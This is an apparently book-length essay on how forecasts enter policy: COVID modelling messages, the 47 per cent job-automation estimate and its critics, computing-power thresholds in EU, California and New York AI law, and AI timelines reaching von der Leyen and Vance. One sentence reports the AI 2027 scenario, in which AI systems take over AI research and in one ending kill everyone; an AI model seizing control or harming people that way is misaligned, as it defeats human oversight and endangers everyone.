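The researchers got similar results with real quotations. After people read a remark in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, played down the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13 per cent, and support for science in general also fell. Criticism by John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had no comparable effect. Douglas Kriner argues that people expected Republicans to attack the models and so learned little when they did.

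Kreps and Kriner also tested alarming language like that of an article in *The Atlantic*, which called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Such messages raised support for using models by 21 per cent, mostly among people who knew less about science. Messages that admitted uncertainty were less persuasive. Trust in science tended to fall when participants learned that scientists had reversed their projections.

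Cornell University announced the research under the headline *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), although sensational messages initially raised support for the models in the experiment. Confidence would erode only if the projections later proved inaccurate and people noticed. The experiments support a warning about this risk, but they did not follow participants over the following months to see whether the support gained through alarm faded.

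In March 2020, British advisers considered alarming the public. Wood and colleagues quote a paper from the government's behavioural science group which said that complacent people should be made to feel more personally threatened through "hard hitting emotional messaging". Kreps and Kriner's results suggest that such messaging could have worked in the short term. Their results are a poor guide to its effect on the advisers' reputation, because no participant in the experiment later learned that officials had set out to frighten them.

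A second experiment tested what happens when a scientific institution takes a political side. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). He told a random half about the endorsement and the rest about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

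Among Trump supporters, the message reduced trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short text, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source rose by only 0.11. Zhang then offered everyone articles about vaccines and new variants. About 37 per cent of Trump supporters who had not heard of the endorsement asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23 per cent of those who had. The endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists, but by much less, 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. It did not noticeably change either group's view of the two candidates.

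Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who already knew of it. Kriner explained the Cuomo result similarly, and together the experiments suggest that people change their minds about science mainly when a political message surprises them. If so, a government's citation should have little effect when everyone expects it. The complaints in October 2020 may have been more damaging than usual because they came from the prime minister's own party, but nobody has tested this.

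Neither experiment reproduced what happens when a government cites a forecast. Kreps and Kriner mostly studied politicians who criticised models, and Zhang studied scientists who supported a politician. Zhang also told people about an endorsement they might never have come across, so his results do not measure how much it harmed *Nature* nationally. He questioned each person only once and says it is still unknown whether the effects last.

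Repeated surveys are better evidence about lasting trust, although they cannot isolate a cause. In Germany, *An anchor in troubled times* found that 81 per cent of people in April 2020 wanted political decisions about the virus to follow science, and that this support did not fall significantly during the pandemic. Only 56 per cent had agreed with a similar statement in September 2019, but it was about climate change. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, analysed five Finnish surveys from April 2020 to March 2022. Trust in science stayed high throughout, while trust in the health ministry declined early in the pandemic. David Goldston had warned that people who dislike politicians may come to dislike the science those politicians cite, but at least in Finland, many people seem to have lost some trust in the ministry without losing trust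 in scientists.

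## The estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs could be automated

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford engineer Michael Osborne estimated that computers and robots could take over about 47 per cent of American jobs. They were judging technology that employers had barely begun to use, so they had less evidence than epidemic modellers, who could count the first infections. Within three years the Bank of England's chief economist and the White House were using their results. Other researchers soon put the share at 9 per cent, and in 2025 an American senator's staff published a much larger estimate obtained from ChatGPT.

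### Seventy occupations and nine ratings

Nobody had a list of occupations that machine learning had already eliminated, so Frey and Osborne started from expert opinion. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read official descriptions of 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt sure about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged that the best available equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and 0 if not.

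To extend the labels to 702 occupations, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates the abilities each occupation requires. They picked nine ratings for things that computers did badly, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They then trained a classifier, a program that finds how the ratings of the occupations labelled 1 differ from those labelled 0. It gives each occupation a score, f, and converts the score into a probability that the occupation can be automated:

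probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 gives 0.7.

Frey and Osborne counted everyone who worked in an occupation with a probability of automation above 0.7. These workers held 47 per cent of the 138 million jobs in the data, or about 65 million. Another 19 per cent of jobs were in occupations with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, so a lower cut-off could have raised the estimate to as much as 66 per cent.

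Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it against the other half. Given one occupation the experts had labelled automatable and one they had labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This suggests the experts' labels were consistent, but the experts could all have been wrong in the same way. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until somebody automates it.

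### A number without a date

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". An employer with access to cheap labour may not buy a machine that could do the job, and a regulator may forbid its use. Workers who lose some tasks to a computer may spend the time on others. The estimate covers only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, so it leaves out new ones. It applies over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

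The 47 per cent estimate in "The Future of Employment" is closer to a projection than to a forecast, since it describes what technology could do if the experts' labels were right. But the paper also encouraged people to read the estimate as a forecast. It said that computers would probably replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and its abstract gives the 47 per cent without a date or caveat.

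### What officials did with it

Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, used the method in *Labour's Share*, a speech to the Trades Union Congress in November 2015. He said that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones could be at risk. His American figure is higher than the 65 million in the original paper because he did not use a cut-off. He multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by its probability of automation and added up the results. An occupation with a million workers and a probability of 0.6 adds 600,000 to Haldane's total but nothing to Frey and Osborne's, because it falls below their cut-off.

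The choice of which jobs to count mattered in Britain too. Haldane reported that roughly a third of British jobs had a probability of automation above 66 per cent. Britain had about 31 million workers, so counting only those jobs would have given about 10 million.

Haldane kept many of the caveats. He called the estimate "broad brush", said the jobs were "potentially automatable", and warned that such projections "may be far too pessimistic", as earlier ones had been. *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (Chu, 2015) dropped Haldane's "up to" and opened with "some fifteen million" jobs at risk in the coming decades.

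In February 2016 the Council of Economic Advisers (2016), which advises the American president, used the paper in the annual *Economic Report of the President*. The council grouped the occupations by hourly wage and took the median probability of automation in each group. The median was 83 per cent for occupations paying less than $20, 31 per cent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 per cent for those paying more. The council was arguing for training and education, and the ranking of the groups mattered more to that argument than the 47 per cent total.

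CIO's *U.S. sees robots taking well-paying jobs* kept the word "median" and added that the council could not predict how the economy would respond. In *White House: Robots are coming for low-wage workers' jobs*, the Washington Examiner (2016) reported "an 83 percent chance" that low-wage workers would have their jobs taken over, which turned a median probability that machines could do a job into the probability that they would. Distance from the research does not fully explain such changes, since even the Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey worked, summarised the paper as concluding that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk of replacement within two decades.

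Critics also objected to the White House's use of the numbers. *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots*, published in the conservative Heritage Foundation's Daily Signal, argued that the 70 labels were speculative because they did not come from occupations that had already disappeared. This was true, and Frey and Osborne had themselves called the labels subjective.

Both institutions used the estimate before it had passed peer review at a journal. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* accepted *The future of employment* on 19 August 2016, almost three years after Frey and Osborne first circulated it (Frey and Osborne, 2016). Economists often rely on working papers, but readers who took the White House's citation as a sign of quality were trusting an estimate that no journal had finished reviewing.

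### Why rating tasks gives a smaller share

Suppose a country has 100 clerks and 100 carers. Experts read the standard job descriptions and decide that computers could do a clerk's work but not a carer's, so half of the jobs count as at risk.

Researchers then ask each worker what they do, and count a job only if computers could do more than 70 per cent of it. Sixteen of the 100 clerks spend nearly all their time entering figures, and computers could do 80 per cent of their work. The other 84 also train colleagues and argue with suppliers, so computers could do only half of theirs. Two of the carers spend most of their day on forms.

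| | Workers | At risk, rating whole occupations | At risk, rating each worker's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Carers | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of all jobs | | 50% | 9% |

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a more detailed version of this calculation in 2016 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their tasks, and found that 9 per cent of jobs were highly automatable, both on average and in the United States. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also writing for the OECD, put the share at 14 per cent across 32 countries and expected another 32 per cent of jobs to change substantially.

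The OECD researchers had good evidence that jobs with the same title differ, but a low share of highly automatable jobs does not mean that few people will lose their jobs. In the invented country, only 16 clerks count as at risk, yet computers could do about 55 per cent of all the clerks' work. If an office had no more clerical work than before, it could reorganise that work and keep only 45 of every 100 clerks.

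The two approaches gave more similar results on which workers were most exposed. Slides published by the National Academies show the White House's figures by wage beside Arntz and colleagues' figures by education, which fall from 44 per cent of the least educated workers to none of the most educated.

### American jobs since 2013

American employment has grown since the paper appeared, from about 136 million people on employers' payrolls in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Frey and Osborne did not forecast mass job losses within ten years, though this growth would be strong evidence against such a forecast. Their "decade or two" runs until 2033.

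*Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), published by ITIF, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, accused Frey and Osborne of having "wrongly predicted the loss of 47 percent of jobs". ITIF pointed out that between 2013 and 2021 the number of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk list, rose by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, who were at the bottom, fell by 8.9 per cent.

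The number of heavy-truck drivers, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 0.79 probability of automation, rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to about 2 million in 2023. The number of telemarketers, rated at 0.99, fell by more than half. Examples are easy to find on either side, and two occupations out of 702 prove little. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez ran a fairer test for the OECD in 2021, using the 2018 risk estimates to compare whole groups of occupations. Across 21 countries, employment grew between 2012 and 2019 by about 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. The ranking therefore had some predictive value, although the high-risk jobs did not disappear.

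Chatbots that write fluently may have made Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs by risk of automation less useful, because the pair expected creative and social skills to protect workers for a decade or two. They gave developers of software applications only a 0.04 probability of being automated, although elsewhere in the paper they wrote that computers might soon do much of a software engineer's work.

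Studies of employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have found little change overall. In October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole. But in August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford had reported, using payroll records, that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19 per cent.

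Casilli, in *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, objects that jobs are more than collections of tasks, and notes that Brynjolfsson runs a company that sells task-based analysis to businesses. That business interest is a reason to check Brynjolfsson's study carefully. The objection about tasks affects how the researchers grouped occupations, but they measured the fall in employment from payroll records. The cause of the fall is harder to identify, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. If AI is responsible, its first effect may be that employers hire fewer beginners, which none of the estimates of jobs at risk would show.

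### Nearly 100 million jobs, according to ChatGPT

In *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), Senator Bernie Sanders's staff calculated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. Sanders led the minority on the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee, so the report came from his side and was not a finding of the whole committee.

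The staff took 15,638 task descriptions from O\*NET and used GPT-4.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to rate how far technology could automate each task within ten years. The four possible ratings ranged from not at all to fully. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people employed in the occupation in 2023.

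| Occupation | Probability that the whole occupation could be automated (Frey and Osborne) | Workers replaced in ten years (Senate HELP Committee staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food workers | 92% | 89% |
| Accountants | 94% | 64% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | 47% |
| Software developers | 4% to 13% | 54% |
| Registered nurses | 1% | 40% |

The columns measure different things, but they clearly disagree about nurses and software developers.

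The newsletter Faster, Please identified the weakest step, while admitting that the method was hard to follow. If AI could do 60 per cent of the tasks in a job, the staff appeared to assume that 60 per cent of the workers would go. That is roughly right only if people buy no more of what the workers produce:

workers needed = workers now × (1 − share of work automated) × growth in output

If AI does 60 per cent of the work and output stays the same, an employer needs 40 of every 100 workers. If lower prices double sales, it needs 80, and if sales rise to two and a half times their original level, it needs all 100. During Trump's first term, the Council of Economic Advisers (2019) called this response of demand to price a key factor and expected AI to increase industrial employment on balance.

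ITIF also notes that about 6 per cent of American workers lose their jobs every year because firms shrink or close. That is nearly 10 million people a year, about the same rate as 97 million in a decade. Total employment has still grown because employers also create jobs, which the staff did not try to estimate. But automation could add to this ordinary turnover, so the comparison does not show that losing 97 million jobs would be harmless.

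GPT-4.1's 15,638 ratings are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a systematic error would affect thousands of them at once. Neither the model nor Frey and Osborne's experts had any record of future automation to consult, but other researchers could question the experts about their reasons.

The staff conceded that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result "one potential future". Sanders was less cautious. Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025) quotes him describing the number as a finding and adding, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate." He presented it alongside proposals that included a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) did report that the analysis was "ChatGPT-based".

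Opponents of the robot tax attacked the report within days. Rinehart (2025), of the pro-market American Enterprise Institute, found "serious issues" with both the report and the tax. But supporters of labour also criticised the report. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* complained that Sanders was repeating the AI industry's hype. *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), from the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, mocked workers' advocates for using a chatbot to research workers.

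Sanders kept campaigning on the issue despite these objections. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause in building data centres. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center* quotes them warning of a race between countries to eliminate "hundreds of millions of jobs", more than the United States has. In December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, but spoke only of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, recalled the warning of nearly 100 million in a sentence that did not mention ChatGPT. Sanders is due to chair the committee from January 2027, so his staff's next estimate may carry more official weight.

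### What became of the 47 per cent

The 47 per cent estimate stayed in official use after the OECD published its estimate of 9 per cent. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President published a report on AI and the economy that gave estimates of threatened jobs ranging from 9 to 47 per cent. The White House presented estimates of AI's effect on growth as a range again in 2026. Citing both job estimates was more honest than choosing one, but a range suggests that the researchers measured the same thing and disagreed about its size. One team had rated occupations and the other had looked at what individual workers do, so a reader could not get a meaningful estimate by taking the midpoint, 28 per cent.

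The three estimates were not independent. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and Nedelkoska and Quintini from the original 70 labels. If the experts in Oxford who assigned those labels misjudged what computers would be able to do, the mistake affected all three estimates.

The 47 per cent estimate lost credibility among specialists as a measure of jobs at risk because the OECD researchers had shown how much it depended on a particular assumption. Its wider authority is harder to measure, since no survey seems to have tracked public belief in it. ITIF still thought it worth attacking twelve years after it appeared. When Sanders's staff listed earlier predictions to support their own, they left out both the 47 per cent estimate and the OECD's replies. They cited OpenAI researchers, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, whose estimates included one of 300 million jobs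 worldwide.

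## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Officials who lost faith in the 47 per cent estimate could leave it out of their next report, but a number in a law stays in force until someone changes the law. Several governments now decide which AI companies to regulate by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

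The scientific basis for these thresholds is the scaling law, which describes how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink by a predictable amount as developers enlarge the model and train it on more text. Scaling laws don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe, which is the concern of the AI legislation.

### How error falls with size and data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers call its average error the loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as models grew and trained for longer, although the curve fitted poorly at the very start of training. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the final losses of the models they had trained:

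L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The team chose the other five values so that the predicted losses matched the observed ones as closely as possible. E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because the next word is not always predictable.

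Suppose a and b are both 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term, and using ten times as much text halves the third. Doing both takes a hundred times as much computing power and leaves E unchanged.

Training compute does not appear in the formula. Researchers estimate it separately, from the roughly two operations per parameter that a model needs to predict each token and the four more it needs to learn from the result:

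training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Two models trained with the same total computing can therefore have different losses if one has too many parameters for the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that DeepMind could have used the computing that trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train a better model with about 40 billion parameters on more text.

### From lower error to greater danger

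A lawmaker who uses this regularity to find dangerous models must assume that lower loss makes a model more capable and that greater capability makes it more dangerous. The formula alone supports neither assumption. It gives an average loss over all kinds of text, so lawmakers cannot use it to predict the loss at which a model will be able to plan a cyberattack.

There is some evidence that capability rises with training compute. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months. The blogger tmychow used them in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* to estimate how scores on standard tests rise with training compute. He found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he says used ten times as much computing in its main training phase as GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend predicted. But he chose the Llama models because their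 methods had hardly changed between releases, while a regulator has to compare models from different companies and years.

Training compute is less closely linked to danger than to capability, because harm also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", since capability is already an imperfect proxy. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes the same objections, drawing on a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Cohere develops language models and has an interest in lighter regulation, but defenders of thresholds also accept much of this argument.

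### What the laws require

The first of these thresholds was in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, EU lawmakers had designed the AI Act around the uses of AI systems, and added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. They wanted a way to pick out the most advanced models, and the Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model that reaches this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A much lower threshold, 10²³, helps determine whether a model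 counts as general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

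California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same definitions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban.

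| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report training and safety tests to the government | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information, report incidents; large companies also publish a risk plan | The Legislature can amend it, with yearly official advice |
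| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | The legislature can amend it |

### Counting a model's operations

The usual estimate shows why two models from the same family can have different legal duties. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

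which is below the EU line. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American ones. The Austrian regulator RTR reached the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The smaller model would cross the EU threshold with the same number of parameters if Meta trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

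A regulator can check the answer by counting hardware. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed but averages 40 per cent of that, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵

A cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm much of this without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), suggests comparing the two methods to verify what developers declare.

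Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers often use one model to write training text for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computing that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. California counts later training as well as the original run. New York's original law covered models distilled from larger ones even if the distilled models fell below the threshold, but the amendments dropped that rule.

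### Better models from less computing

Erben and colleagues warn that the connection between the computing power used in the main training phase and a model's capability has weakened. One reason is that some newer models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. Giving them more time can improve their answers but does not add to their training compute. A developer could therefore make a product more capable without bringing it closer to the legal threshold.

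Better training methods have had a similar effect. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pre-training), then refine it (post-training), for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that post-training methods introduced around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. The estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies between tests.

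OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly, and refining a smaller model took less time. Epoch estimated both totals from outside the company and counted only the final training runs. It thought that, with experiments included, OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

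GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over that period. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from Meta's rivals.

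These estimates matter most for the American thresholds. Outside researchers commonly put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, most of the leading models in Epoch's comparison used less than 6 × 10²⁵, so they would have fallen outside California's definition. A company that trained one model above 10²⁶ and then a better one below that threshold would have to publish a transparency report for the first but not the second.

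Epoch did not think the connection had broken permanently. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That growth would bring more leading models above the threshold, but it would not help regulators compare models that used different methods to reach it.

### The case for a cheap first filter

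Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators need some way to decide which models to examine, and that computing power is the best measure available. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that developers can estimate it before training begins and that outsiders can check it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but regulators can run them only once a model exists, and testing every model would be expensive. Heim and Koessler think that Hooker, in criticizing thresholds, gives too little weight to their limited purpose of selecting models to examine.

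I would not expect a smoke alarm to tell the fire brigade how large a fire is.

A computing-power threshold is useful if crossing it leads to closer examination of the model, and the EU law provides for this. A developer has to test any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a dangerous model can still come under the same rules even if it used less computing power.

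The defence works less well for California. Its definition of a frontier model depends entirely on the operations count, and officials cannot add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Raising or lowering the line

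Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability becomes harder to track as methods improve. The two aims can require moving the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability, while the largest training runs grow fivefold. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ should fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ to keep catching the same capability, or rise to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ to keep catching only the largest models. Researchers can estimate both growth rates, but lawmakers have to decide which models they want to catch.

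The EU has the quickest formal means of revision. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, without a new law. But the article sets no date, and governments disagree about whom the rules should cover. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

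LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that the Commission's priorities in February 2026 included a review of the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July, days before the Commission gained its power to impose fines.

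California gives its officials less power. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state body choose the computing threshold from 2027. The governor vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope. The final version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute meets both criteria well, which favours keeping it even if it becomes a poorer guide to capability.

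New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider further reporting requirements. Cooley does not describe any power to change the statute's 10²⁶ computing-power threshold.

The states' $500 million revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off small companies that cross the 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53's author told the California Legislature that companies above the threshold were "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training, which treats it partly as a sign of wealth. That sign becomes less reliable as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 and New York's original law had instead combined 10²⁶ with a training cost of more than $100 million, so falling prices would eventually have released models from regulation without making them any safer. But revenue doesn't measure a model's abilities, and a small company with a dangerous model would still escape the duty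 to publish a risk plan.

### The standing of the science and of the number

There is little evidence that computing-power thresholds in law made anyone more confident in scaling laws. OpenAI was already increasing its training compute a hundredfold per generation before any government adopted a threshold. Later arguments about whether scaling still worked were about new models. Transformer wrote that GPT-5 had seemed to confirm headlines declaring scaling dead, while tmychow used GPT-4.5's test results to argue that scaling still worked. Neither needed to cite the AI Act, which sets a threshold for the number of operations without mentioning the scaling-law formula.

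The laws gave researchers a reason to scrutinise the thresholds more closely, and much of that scrutiny was unfavourable. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that governments were increasingly relying on thresholds while academic work on them remained scarce. The Commission's research service then recruited 15 outside experts, who produced six studies to help apply the rules for general-purpose models. In one of these, Erben and colleagues admitted that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

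The number nevertheless gained authority among lawmakers. California's definition repeats the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from Biden's order, and New York copied California's definition almost word for word. Both states passed their laws after Trump had revoked the order. The number may be getting locked in, but the laws are too recent to be sure, and copying also has a practical advantage because companies can follow one definition in both states. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes, it must take account of similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards, so adoption by other governments will favour keeping the number.

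## Two short AI timelines that reached political leaders

In May 2025, two political leaders publicly discussed AI forecasts that, unlike a threshold for training compute, gave specific dates. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and, in one ending, kill everyone by mid-2030. By January 2026, scientists had asked von der Leyen to retract her claim, and newspapers were reporting a later timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

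### A sentence in a budget speech

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said officials had committed 90 per cent of the current budget from the start, based on plans made in 2019 and 2020, and gave AI as an example of how such plans become outdated. When those plans were made, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year". She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

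She used one forecast to argue that planners should not depend on forecasts. A vaguer claim about AI would have supported her argument just as well, and she immediately made the same point using storms and floods as examples.

Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out where the date had come from. The Commission eventually supplied its sources, which were statements by the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. As with the British projection of 4,000 deaths a day, people who heard the claim could not judge it because nobody had told them what it was based on.

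On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories. A week later *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, by two of the letter's supporters, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), put the number at more than 200. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists and cognitive scientists among the signatories, a sensible mix for judging a claim about human reasoning.

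The Czech blogger peberanek (2025) reprinted the opening of the letter in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. The letter called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", and warned that repeating them without independent checks undermined Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. The signatories were therefore much more worried that the forecast would damage the Commission's standing than that the Commission would lend the forecast authority.

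The Commission did not retract anything. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson told reporters that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

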